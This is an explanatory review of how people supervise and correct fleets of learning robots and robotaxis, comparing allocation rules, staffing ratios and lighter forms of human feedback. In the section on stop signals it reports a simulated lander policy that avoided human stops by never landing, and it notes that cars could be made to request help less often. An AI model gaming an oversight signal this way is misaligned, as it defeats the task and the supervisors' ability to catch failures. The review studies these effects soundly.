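| Robots chosen at random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertain robots, then stuck ones | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
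| Uncertain or failing robots, then stuck ones | – | – | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| (The supervisors' own policy) | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random choice produced a better policy than C.U.R. for the robot hand and a similar one for the humanoid. The comparison is fair because both rules used roughly the same amount of human time. The results suggest that much of C.U.R.'s advantage during training came from restarting stuck robots, and less from choosing the most instructive moments to teach.

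The robot hand was also the one case where C.U.R. needed more resets than the alternatives, probably because the task was too hard for the policy and every reset gave it another chance to drop the cube. A team whose policy fails constantly might therefore extend the initial period until the policy can do something useful after a reset.

Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors, and ten gave the highest return on human effort in the two walking tasks. Larger groups completed more tasks, but 25 and 50 supervisors did about equally well on the humanoid. A single supervisor spent all their time on resets and still fell behind.

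In the physical test, two people supervised four robot arms, each pushing a small cube to a target. According to Robohub, the arms were in two labs about a kilometre apart, and the people steered them from a third place. C.U.R. again did best on every measure, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues explain that risk is harder to estimate from camera images, and that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which inflates the uncertainty score. There was also less to gain from clever allocation with only two arms per person, and some of the people helping were the researchers themselves.

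### The assumptions behind it

Several assumptions make the fleet easier to supervise than a real one. Every supervisor is equally skilled, every reset takes the same time, and there are no network delays. Most importantly, supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly.

The queueing example shows how much instant switching matters. If the supervisor of ten robots needs an extra half-minute per request to work out what has happened, helping takes 1.5 minutes instead of one. The average wait rises from 1.7 minutes to 4.6, the share of the fleet standing still rises from 21% to 38%, and the supervisor is busy 93% of the time. A small delay per request has a large effect when the supervisor is already busy, so a rule that sends people to a new robot every five steps could do much worse with human supervisors than it did in simulation.

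Perfect awareness is also unrealistic. According to *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets, many existing systems offer limited support for stepping in while robots are at work, and often give operators only static displays or plans to review afterwards.

### When supervisors do the task differently

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) dropped the assumption that all supervisors act alike. If one person pushes a cube clockwise around an obstacle and another pushes it anticlockwise, an ordinary network may average the two and push the cube straight into the obstacle. An ensemble can also seem uncertain when supervisors choose different directions, as in the circle example from *Diff-DAgger*.

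Their policy gives every possible action an "energy", which is lower for better actions, so that several different actions can score well at once. To measure uncertainty, the software trains two such models and compares their whole distributions of actions instead of single proposals. The measure is the Jeffreys divergence:

D = average of (E₂ − E₁) over model 1's actions + average of (E₁ − E₂) over model 2's actions

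where E₁ and E₂ are the energies that the two models give an action. If both models choose left and right equally often, D is 0, although any two sampled actions may differ. If one model is split evenly and the other chooses left 90% of the time, D is 0.88.

The IIFL rule helps the most uncertain robots first, then stuck ones. In a simulated cube-stacking task, supervisors with four different ways of gripping a cube helped 100 robots. The fleet stacked an average of 26.7 cubes with IIFL, compared with 7.0 with the older method and none when supervisors helped robots at random. The policy did not learn during this test, so the gain came from a better starting policy and from directing help to the right robots.

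Datta and colleagues also ran a physical test with four robot arms and two people, who favoured different directions around the obstacle. The fleet reached 36.3 targets on average with IIFL and 7.0 with the older method. But the new policy reached 20.3 without any steering help, so the policy probably accounts for more of the improvement than the allocation does. Choosing an action with the new policy takes 82 times as much computing as with an ordinary network, although estimating uncertainty for 100 robots still takes less than a second.

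### Copying the supervisor's own choices

C.U.R. uses an order that its designers chose. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the order from the supervisor. A person first supervises four robots, few enough to monitor, and the software records which one they choose to steer. It then applies the same preferences to a fleet of twelve.

The method assumes that every robot has a score, φ, for how useful it would be to take it over, and that the chance of the person choosing robot i is

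e^φ(i) / (the sum of e^φ for all the robots)

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the person chooses them 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. The software finds the scores that best explain the person's choices. It treats each choice as a comparison, so a robot that the person passed over may still have needed help, only less urgently. In a simulation, scores learned this way agreed with the simulated supervisor's true first choice 79% of the time. A simpler model, which treated every unchosen robot as not needing help, agreed 32% of the time.

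Twelve people then used the system to guide twelve simulated robots through a video game. They either chose robots themselves or let the software switch them to a new robot every 15 steps. The human-robot team did significantly better with the software's choices. People also found the job easier, rating it 4.5 out of 7 compared with 2.9. The policy that learned from their steering was slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. As with C.U.R., choosing well helped the fleet's immediate performance more clearly than its learning.

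An earlier version of the interface highlighted a robot and left the decision to the person, but this tended to confuse people, who preferred automatic switching. Automatic switching removes the effort of choosing, but it also leaves supervisors without a pause because the software always gives them another robot to steer.

The method also depends on people choosing well when they have only four robots. Hoque and colleagues doubt that people can, and their user study with three robots supports that doubt. The software may therefore learn a person's oversights along with their judgement.

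### Putting a price on a supervisor's time

The best assignment would account for everything that could later happen to every robot. Software can calculate it exactly for a few robots, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, therefore treat the problem as a restless bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing which slot machines to play. The bandit is restless because the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them, as robots do when nobody helps them.

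Their solution gives each robot a number called the Whittle index. If a robot had to pay a fee for every step of help, help would be worth buying only when the fee was low enough. The index is the fee at which helping and not helping are equally good. If two operators are available and the robots' indices are 9, 6, 2 and −1, the operators help the first two robots. The software calculates each robot's index separately, so adding a robot doesn't change the others' indices.

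This only makes sense if a robot that isn't worth helping at one fee is never worth helping at a higher one. Dahiya and colleagues proved this for robots that stop because they are unsure how to go on. It also holds for robots that need resetting, as long as they don't fail too often and operators have a reasonable chance of freeing them.

In simulations of delivery robots crossing a city, the method kept costs within 1.13 times the minimum in problems small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators. In larger problems, with up to 25 robots, it did better than all the other practical rules. The worst rule was to help only robots that were already stuck, partly because its operators had nothing to do when no robot was stuck. Operators under the other rules could use that time to steer a slow or vulnerable robot and prevent a fault.

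The software needs each robot's chances of success and failure, with and without help. Teams can estimate these chances from records if the policy is fixed, but during training the chances change with every update. Dahiya and colleagues' index doesn't include the value of a correction as training data because the robots in their study did not learn.

### When the right order depends on who else is waiting

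Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied the same problem for several software agents that share one person. Each agent is missing a piece of information, and it can either search its records or ask the person, who can answer one question at a time. They proved that no score calculated separately for each agent, such as the Whittle index, can always give the best order.

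Their example has three tasks:

- **A** is urgent and costs 4 for every period of delay, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself.
- **B** costs 1 per period, and its agent has a 10% chance.
- **C** costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can answer.

A search costs 0.01 and takes one period. Asking and answering a question together cost 0.10. The totals below are the expected costs until every task is finished.

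| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With two tasks, the person should answer A first. The first period adds a penalty of 5 for delay, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for B's search. There is then a 90% chance that B still needs an answer, which adds another 1.10, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.99 = 6.10. Adding C reverses the order, even though A and B are unchanged. The person should now answer B first and let A search, because A will probably solve its own problem and leave the person free for C.

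The same could happen with robots that sometimes free themselves. If several other robots certainly need a person, it might be worth leaving an urgent request from such a robot for a few seconds. Simple scores can still be useful, though. The two orders differ in cost by only about 4%, and Dahiya and colleagues' index came close to the best possible result in most of their tests.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates the total cost by adding the cost of each task alone and an extra charge for every pair of tasks that share the person. Suppose two tasks need the person and cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The task that costs 1 should wait, for two extra periods on average, so the charge for that pair is 2. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average within 0.07% of the minimum, and 18 to 31% lower than that of three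 common rules for when to ask the person. The method assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that each agent's chance of finding the answer itself is known.

They also found that an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. In one of their examples, an extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Most robots can't do this, because a robot stuck on one part of its task usually can't move on to another. But a robot that could sort other parcels while waiting for help with a difficult one would have a reason to ask early.

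### Requests that cannot wait

All of these rules assume that a robot can wait for help. In the ten-robot example, 73% of requests arrive while the supervisor is busy, which would be unacceptable for a car about to join a motorway. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, analysed this case for remotely supervised self-driving cars. Their software calls a supervisor if the merging car and another vehicle could both reach the merging point within the five to eight seconds that a person needs to take control.

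Hickert and colleagues studied how many supervisors a shared group of self-driving cars needs to make it extremely unlikely that a car will need help when nobody is free. They calculated that cooperation between cars can improve the reliability of supervision by orders of magnitude. If self-driving cars share their plans and make room for each other, fewer merges need a person, and the number of supervisors per car falls as more self-driving cars join the traffic. They conclude that preventing requests is more effective than adding supervisors. Their analysis is mathematical, covers only merging, and relies on a remote driver who is alert enough to take over within seconds.

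## How many robots do supervisors look after in practice?

Fan-out and queueing models estimate how many robots one person could look after. In practice, two people looked after twelve robots in HELP, the training system that Zhai and colleagues built at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### Two people and twelve robots

The robots do laboratory chores, such as moving test tubes between racks. The Floor Operator carries a small Bluetooth keyboard and, when an attempt is going wrong, presses a key that makes that robot drop its planned movements and wait. The Teleoperator, who works through a virtual-reality interface, gets a notification, and the software switches the view to that robot's cameras. After the attempt, the robot locks itself so that the Floor Operator can safely reset the scene. The Floor Operator often arranges the objects in ways the policy has failed on before, so that the next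 attempts expose the same weakness.

If the network loses a few of the Teleoperator's commands, the policy fills the gap by estimating what the person was about to do. During a longer interruption, the robot holds still.

Software can also call the Teleoperator. A small vision-language model learns when to call from the Floor Operator's keypresses, much as AIM learns from a supervisor's takeovers. It treats the robot's observations at the moment of each call as examples of needing help, and moments from normal attempts as examples of not needing it. This adds no labelling work, but the model can only learn to recognise trouble that the Floor Operator noticed. Zhai and colleagues do not report how accurate the model is or how many takeovers it started, so it is hard to tell how much watching it saves.

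### Reusing what the robots recorded

Twelve robots produce far more video than two people can review, and much of it mixes good and bad behaviour. A robot may drop a beaker, pick it up again and finish the task. Training the next policy on every successful attempt in full would teach it to fumble and recover, which is slower than doing the task without the mistake.

HELP therefore uses a critic, a large vision-language model that scores task progress throughout a recording. A score of 0 is the starting state, 100 is a finished task, and a negative score means the state is worse than at the start. The critic uses the rises and falls in the score to divide the recording into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery. The policy trains on the progress and recovery stretches, together with the Teleoperator's corrections and the original demonstrations.

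To build the critic, annotators scored about 332,000 moments in nearly 25,000 training videos and described what was happening at each one. On new videos, its scores were off by an average of 7.6 points, against 12.4 for the best alternative. It was less good at detecting when a task was going backwards. On a ranking measure for such moments, it scored 39 out of 100, and the best alternative scored 22.

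The trained policies improved greatly on all four tasks. Throughput in the table is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Success, first policy | Success, final policy | Throughput, first policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 80% | 10 | 19 | 42 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 90% | 13 | 18 | 42 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 95% | 14 | 20 | 37 |
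| Set up a magnetic stirrer | 55% | 90% | 66 | 112 | – |

The stirrer task needed only one round. On the refrigerator task, attempts took 72 seconds at first, 85 after the first round and 67 after the second. Zhai and colleagues attribute the initial slowdown to the corrections, which taught the robot to recover from mistakes it was still making. By the second round, it made fewer mistakes.

To measure how much the robots' own recordings contributed, the team trained a second policy in each round from the same starting point, with the same number of human corrections but no robot recordings. In the second refrigerator round, corrections alone raised throughput from 19 to 33, while corrections plus the selected recordings raised it to 42, a gain 1.64 times as large. Over seven such comparisons, adding the recordings made the throughput gain 1.20 to 3.43 times as large and the success rate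 gain 1.5 to 3 times as large.

These comparisons show that the recordings are worth using, but not that the critic's cutting made them useful, because no policy was trained on the same recordings uncut. Some of the differences are also small. In the first microplate round, the two policies were only 5 percentage points apart. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 trials per policy, so this gap would be a single trial.

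The comparisons don't test the staffing, because the same two people looked after the same twelve robots in both conditions. Zhai and colleagues tried no other arrangement and did not measure workload. They define human efficiency as improvement per unit of human labour and time, but they count corrections (1,627 across the four tasks) rather than hours.

### How busy twelve robots keep two people

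A person looking after twelve robots may not be able to keep them all working. The final refrigerator policy took about 67 seconds per attempt, so twelve robots running continuously would finish an attempt every 5.6 seconds. After each attempt, someone has to take a beaker out of a refrigerator. If each reset took 15 seconds, the Floor Operator could keep only four or five robots running and would have no time left to watch them.

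The Teleoperator would face a similar problem at the start of training. The first refrigerator policy failed in 80% of its 72-second attempts, so twelve robots running it continuously would produce a failure about every 7.5 seconds. Nobody can correct failures that fast, so the robots must have often stood still, or the two people let many failures go uncorrected, or both.

The reported throughput of 42 beakers an hour does not account for this waiting. It is close to the success rate times the number of attempts that fit into an hour (80% of 3,600 / 67.2 is about 43), with no time subtracted for resets. It is a fair measure of the policy, but a laboratory with one Floor Operator would get fewer beakers an hour from each of twelve robots.

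### Larger fleets

Three other training fleets of 2026 used robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. *SOP* (2026) describes ten two-armed robots that shared one policy. Four restocked shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. People took over in difficult moments. A central computer continuously retrained the policy and sent the robots updates. After three hours, the policy succeeded in 94 to 98% of trials on the three tasks.

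*SOP* does not report how many people supervised its robots, which makes one of its main results hard to interpret. The team trained fleets of one, two and four robots on shelf restocking and measured how long each fleet took to reach 80% success.

| Robots | Success after three hours | Time to reach 80% | Total robot time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 minutes | 4.2 hours |
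| 4 | 92.5% | 72 minutes | 4.8 hours |

Four robots reached the target 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 65% more robot time in total. Whether they saved labour depends on the staffing. If each robot had its own supervisor, the four robots also used 65% more human time than one robot did. If one person watched all four, they used about 60% less.

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on sixteen robots for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. The eight tasks included making tea and packing shoes. Operators took over when they judged it necessary, and the software learned from their corrections and from the robots' successes and failures. The policy scored 95% on average, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, with partial credit given on the longer tasks.

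This paper does not give the number of supervisors either, but its other figures limit how much the staffing ratio could have mattered. Before the fleet started, people had recorded 337 hours of demonstrations and spent another 188 hours deliberately exploring ways to fail. Even with one supervisor per robot, four hours of fleet training would have added only 64 hours to those 525. A better staffing ratio during the online stage would therefore have saved at most about a tenth of the total. Supervision would make up a larger share if the fleet kept learning for months.

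The largest of the three fleets in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) had 96 robots. The robots first learned five tasks from demonstrations and human takeovers. On the three hardest tasks, adding robots at this stage helped only up to a point, after which success levelled off on two and fell on the third. The paper gives limited human capacity to monitor and intervene as one possible reason, along with changes in the data that the larger fleets collected.

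The next stage involved no takeovers. After a failed attempt, the software searched successful attempts for moments like the last few seconds before the failure, and trained on those moments more often. People still marked each attempt as a success or failure, watched for danger and reset the scene. On the task of packing a phone and its accessories into a box, training with all 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%.

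Even without takeovers, the fleet still needed operators. During a one-day run, an average of 65 robots were working and the fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, so each robot stood still for about 1.3 minutes between attempts. Equipment faults accounted for only 1.3% of robot time, so most of the idle time probably went on resets and on waiting for someone to do them. If a reset took half a minute, 24 resets a minute would keep 12 people continuously busy. The whole fleet also stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

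### Robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have published much higher ratios of machines to people. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's remote assistance agents give advice and do not drive. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told Senator Ed Markey that it had never used remote driving to perform driving tasks. Some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but they had done so only in training.

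The figure of 43 cars per agent overstates the workload, because some of the fleet is always parked, charging or under repair. Agent time per ride is a better measure. With 70 agents on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week. The cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time, so there are at most about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride.

The ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars is weak evidence of how often the cars need advice. Every ride could include two half-minute requests, and the agents would still be free more than 40% of the time. A commentary on Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improving living conditions, argues that 70 agents could cover 3,000 cars only if the cars handled the vast majority of situations alone. That is probably right if situations are measured by time, but not necessarily if they are counted by ride.

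It also understates the number of employees needed. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Seventy seats need about 294 people before holidays and sick leave, or roughly one employee for every ten cars.

The same commentary reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, and later relaxed the rule. It attributes the requirement partly to worries about taxi drivers' jobs. Such a legal minimum may differ a lot from the number of cars one person could handle.

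### Why one ratio cannot stand in for another

Dividing the time of the people on duty by the number of machines puts these arrangements on one scale.

| Arrangement | Machines | People on duty | Human minutes per machine per hour | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated training of one robot | 1 | 1 | 60 | Watching and correcting |
| *Fleet-DAgger*, physical test | 4 | 2 | 30 | Correcting robots chosen by software |
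| Former Chinese rule for robotaxis | 3 | 1 | 20 | Standing by for safety |
| HELP | 12 | 2 | 10 | Watching, correcting and resetting |
| Waymo | 3,000 | about 70 | 1.4 | Answering requests for advice |

When people only answer requests, their work depends on how often requests arrive and how long each takes. If the cars request help half as often, the same staff can cover about twice as many. People who have to notice problems unprompted gain much less from a more reliable machine, because they must keep watching it and tend to miss rare failures. The table therefore doesn't show that robot training could soon run on 1.4 minutes per robot-hour.

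At the time of the Tempe crash in 2018, Uber had one person in each of its self-driving test cars to catch what the software missed, which is 60 human minutes per hour of driving. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but much of the gap between 60 minutes and 1.4 minutes comes from the change in the supervisor's job.

Training also creates work that a taxi service does not have. A robotaxi finishes one ride and drives to the next, but after a robot puts a beaker in a refrigerator, a person usually has to take the beaker out again. This work grows with the number of attempts, so a faster policy needs more resets per hour. Trainers also try to cause failures, as HELP's Floor Operator does by setting up difficult scenes. Once a policy rarely fails, the team is likely to move on to a harder task, where the robot needs more help again.

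The people in a training fleet can also see the robots and step in without a request. Remote agents who handle only requests cannot, so their safety record depends on the cars requesting help when they should. Senator Markey's office (2026), in its report on remote assistance, makes the related argument that a driverless car needs much stricter safeguards than one with a human backup behind the wheel. A company could even improve its staffing ratio by making its cars request help less often, whether or not their driving had improved.

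Senator Markey had sent 14 questions about remote operations to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. The questions covered how often people intervene, what qualifications the operators have and how long signals take to travel between car and operator. When the report came out in March 2026, his office described a patchwork of safety practices and a "stunning lack of transparency". The frequency of intervention would be the most useful of these figures to have alongside a staffing ratio, because it would show whether 70 agents are answering a few difficult requests or many easy ones.

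## Can people give cheaper help than a full takeover?

Waymo's remote agents spend less than two minutes per ride, partly because they give advice and leave the driving to the car. Robot trainers have tried similar ways to reduce the supervisor's work, such as having the supervisor press a stop button, say a sentence or let software do most of the correcting. These methods shorten each correction, but correcting is often a small part of the job.

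### One failed grasp, three kinds of help

Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to pick up a mug by its handle and put it on a shelf. Twelve seconds into one attempt, its gripper is about to close beside the handle. The robot carries out 20 actions a second, each with seven numbers: three for position, three for the angle of the hand and one for the gripper. The times in this example are invented.

| Help | Human time | What the software receives | What it still lacks |
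|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover that finishes the task | 8 seconds | 160 actions (1,120 numbers) and the moment of takeover | The reason for the correction |
| "Move left until the handle is between the fingers" | 3 seconds | A goal that also applies to other mugs | The movements that achieve it |
| Stop button | 0.5 seconds | The moment at which something was wrong | What was wrong and what to do instead |

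The stop takes 94% less time than the takeover. But if the robot fails in one attempt out of five, the supervisor also spends 92 seconds watching four successful attempts and the first 12 seconds of the failed one. The total is 100 seconds with a takeover, 95 with a sentence and 92.5 with a stop, so the stop takes only 7.5% less time overall than the takeover. The stop also leaves the mug on the table, which matters if the robot was doing useful work.

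### A stop signal alone

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) taught a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements from stop signals. A person followed it with a remote control and switched off the autopilot when the robot hit an obstacle, strayed into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then steered it back to the pavement, but the robot did not learn from that steering. A network learned to predict how likely the person was to switch off the autopilot, given the camera image and a planned series of turns. The robot chose the turns with the lowest predicted risk and drove better than robots trained with behavioural cloning or an earlier reinforcement learning method.

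The method required no demonstrations of good driving, but a person had to follow the robot for six hours and 17.4 km. The data contain 1,926 switch-offs, about one every 11 seconds.

Pavement driving suits this method because avoiding mistakes is nearly the whole task. On other tasks, a policy can avoid mistakes without doing what it was meant to do. In one simulation in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), the supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it was never stopped but also never landed.

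How much a stop signal teaches depends on how strict the supervisor is. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. If the supervisor stops only dangerous actions, many useless policies avoid them too. Pronovost and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training objective. At each step, their method, RIFT, gives the policy a reward of

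−(chance of a stop) − ω × (distance from the starting policy)

where the distance measures how differently the two policies choose actions, and ω is a weight. The lander then keeps whatever it already knew about landing and changes mainly what led to stops. RIFT improved policies across a wide range of supervisors, including ones who stopped the robot several steps too late.

The extra term helps only if the starting policy knows something about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that had learned from stop signals alone and succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT barely changed its success rate. The starting knowledge usually comes from demonstrations, so someone has already given the robot full control data. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs.

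*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes a system that uses brain signals as feedback, so the person doesn't even have to press a button. Sensors on the scalp record the brain's response when the person sees the robot make a mistake. Software estimates the probability that the person perceived an error and turns it into a reward. The person doesn't have to give feedback deliberately, but still has to watch the robot and notice the mistake.

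### Stepping in as a penalty

A takeover also contains a stop signal, because the supervisor has judged that something was wrong. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) train on that judgement by scoring the robot's last step before an intervention −1 and every other step 0. Reinforcement learning then looks for behaviour that maximises the total score. The researchers reason that people can often recognise a mistake without being able to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has correctly recognised the danger, but the car should learn to avoid the situation rather than to brake hard.

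Luo and colleagues compare worst-case guarantees for RLIF and DAgger. In simplified form, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

- **DAgger:** S + δε / (1 − γ)
- **RLIF:** the smaller of S and J, + δε / (1 − γ)

S is the shortfall of the person's own steering, J is the shortfall of the standard by which the person judges the robot, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The last term grows with the size of error the person tolerates (δ) and how often the policy's choices differ from the person's (ε). If a clumsy operator with good judgement has an S of 85 and a J of 10, the main part of the limit falls from 85 to 10.

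The simulation results fit this. In one simulation, the supervisor of a hopping robot scored only about 15 on a scale where a good expert scores 100. The policy scored 25 when trained with HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor, and 108 when trained with RLIF. RLIF's score fell to 75 when the supervisor stepped in at random moments. On a harder task, turning a pen in a robot hand, the supervisor scored about 10. The policy scored 29 with HG-DAgger, 64 with RLIF, and 28 with RLIF when the supervisor stepped in at random moments.

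These simulated supervisors nearly always stepped in when the robot's action was worse than their own by a set amount. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people seem to respond more to lost progress, so RLIF may often penalize a harmless step. Reinforcement learning can pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps, but RLIF did worse in Pronovost and colleagues' tests when interventions came late.

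RLIF also worked with a person supervising a real robot. After 20 minutes of training, including resets, it fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance in every test attempt. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of attempts. But the operator still took over with a 3D mouse, so the experiment does not show that a signal alone would have been enough.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) notes that earlier work had not examined which features of a robot's motion make people step in. Without knowing this, it is hard to say how much we can infer from when a person takes over.

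### Previewing the robot's next move

Many robots plan a short series of movements at a time, so a supervisor can see a mistake before it happens. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, a system in which the operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the real workspace. The preview covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half-second. If the plan looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger and steers until it looks right.

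The policy keeps planning during the takeover, although the robot does not follow its plans. The software pairs each rejected plan with what the robot did over the same 1.5 seconds. It leaves out the plan on display when the operator lets go, because it treats that plan as accepted. A four-second takeover with eight new plans therefore gives seven pairs. Training then favours the correction over the rejected plan in each pair. This is preference learning, but the preferences come from the operator's steering, so nobody has to choose between options.

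With five correction attempts per condition, PHIL raised average success from 44.0% with HG-DAgger to 70.3% for one type of policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a VLA. Policies trained on previewed corrections also made fewer recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. HG-DAgger policies made 214 such movements in 120 successful attempts after training on ordinary corrections, and 21 after training on previewed ones.

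Separate tests show which part of the system helped. The table gives average success rates over four tasks, with 100 trials per entry, for policies that started from very few demonstrations.

| Corrections used for training | Copying the corrections | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two attempts with preview, three without | 52% | 12% |

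The preview did little for ordinary copying, and preference learning helped only when every correction was previewed. Copying a mixture of both kinds did almost as well as the full system, so the case for PHIL is weaker than its main results suggest. The drop to 12% is also a practical concern, because a tired operator will sometimes react late even with a preview.

Jiang and colleagues expect the preview to make the robot's behaviour easier to anticipate, but they measured policy success, not operator workload. The operator still has to check a new plan every half-second. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* also derives preferences from takeovers, to learn from supervisors who step in late.

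### Saying what went wrong

One sentence can describe a correction that applies to many situations. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, YAY Robot, that trained one network to give language instructions to another, which moved the robot. OLAF, published in 2023, used a vision-language model to replace the robot's mistaken actions with ones that fit the person's words, then trained on the result. It needed several dozen corrections.

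The weakness of this approach is that someone or something has to turn the words into movement. When Bahety and colleagues tested their own version of OLAF, it generally did worse than HG-DAgger because the actions the model picked were often inaccurate.

Their system, OopsieRecover, asks the person for both a takeover and a sentence, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". It uses them as follows:

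- A vision-language model identifies the objects in the sentence, and the software tracks them as sets of points in space.
- The model writes a short scoring program. One part decides when the correction applies, such as when the mug is near the plate. The other gives a penalty, such as one for tilting the mug.
- The software tests the program on the recording. The penalty must be higher before the takeover than during the correction, and the program must detect the problem before the person stepped in. If it fails, the model revises it.
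- In later attempts, if the program detects the same problem, the software compares several movements that the VLA proposes and picks the one with the lowest predicted penalty.

The VLA does not change. On three real tasks, with three to six corrections each, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% with the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee machine, it succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger succeeded 28% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about whether HG-DAgger had the same number of corrections or three times as many, but the gap is large either way.

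A single correction can also apply in new scenes. After one correction about hitting a steam handle, Bahety and colleagues steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the software prevented the collision every time. This reduces the person's work because fewer corrections are needed, although each one takes longer than a plain takeover.

### Adjusting the robot's own motion

Another way to make corrections go further is to keep a policy that mostly works and learn only small changes to it. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, freeze a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and train a second one, called a residual policy, whose output the robot adds to the first:

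robot's action = frozen policy's action + adjustment

The operator still takes over fully. If the frozen policy would move the hand 10 mm down and the operator moves it 6 mm down and 3 mm left, the software records an adjustment of 4 mm up and 3 mm left. It also penalises the three steps before a takeover, by 0.05 for the last step, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the earliest. At seven steps a second, the three steps last less than half a second, so the penalties will miss the original mistake if the operator reacts slowly.

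The human time could instead be spent recording more demonstrations. Recording 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the task, so 20 should take 6 to 12 minutes. The table adds the time for those 20 demonstrations to the full training time, assuming the operator watched throughout.

| Task | 100 demonstrations: human time | Success | Res-HIL: human time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
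| Put a peg in a hole (easy) | 30 min | 84% | 26 min | 100% |
| Put a peg in a hole (hard) | 30 min | 60% | 51 min | 96% |
| Fit a lid into a vent | 45 min | 80% | 54 min | 100% |
| Route a cable, two cameras | 60 min | 80% | 57 min | 88% |
| Route a cable, three cameras | 60 min | 92% | 57 min | 100% |

Over full training, Res-HIL takes at least about as much human time as the demonstrations and produces a better policy, but stopping early can save time. On the cable task with three cameras, Res-HIL reached 92% success after ten minutes of training, by which point it had used about 22 minutes of human time. Demonstrations took 60 minutes to reach the same success rate.

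Iavorskaia and colleagues also describe HiL-ResRL, in which the person supplies the adjustment while the original policy keeps running. That should be easier than steering the whole movement, but they did not compare the two. The closest measurement is from the study of BlenDAgger, which mixes the person's commands with the policy's, and its workload results were inconclusive.

### Handing the corrections to software

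*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a helper program to do most of the demonstrating and correcting. A person demonstrates the task once and marks which parts need precision. In a new attempt, the program finds the object in the camera image, calculates how far it has moved and turned, and adjusts the recorded movement to match.

The helper records the other nine starting demonstrations. It then shares control with the learning policy, with one of the two chosen at random for each stretch of eight actions. The helper's chance of being chosen falls from 70% in the first round to 24% in the fourth, but it always has control near the objects, where precision matters. The person takes over only if the attempt is about to fail.

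Ten people tried this on two simulated tasks, and five of them also tried it on two real ones. The share of actions that came from a person, including the starting demonstrations, was nine to ten times lower than with HG-DAgger and two similar methods. Success rates differed by less than 4 percentage points on average. Participants also reported a much lower workload on the raw NASA-TLX.

| Task | Best standard method | Easy-IIL |
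|---|---|---|
| Basketball into a hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Chicken into a saucepan (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Hang up a cup | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Toy duck into a cooker | 81.7 | 38.3 |

The helper already had success rates of 92% and 89% on the simulated tasks. After the 30 attempts in the main experiment, the policy it taught was slightly worse, at 90% and 86%. The policy overtook the helper after 50 attempts and reached 98% and 94% after 80. Easy-IIL is therefore most useful if the team plans to collect a lot of data, or if the helper is too limited for the final job.

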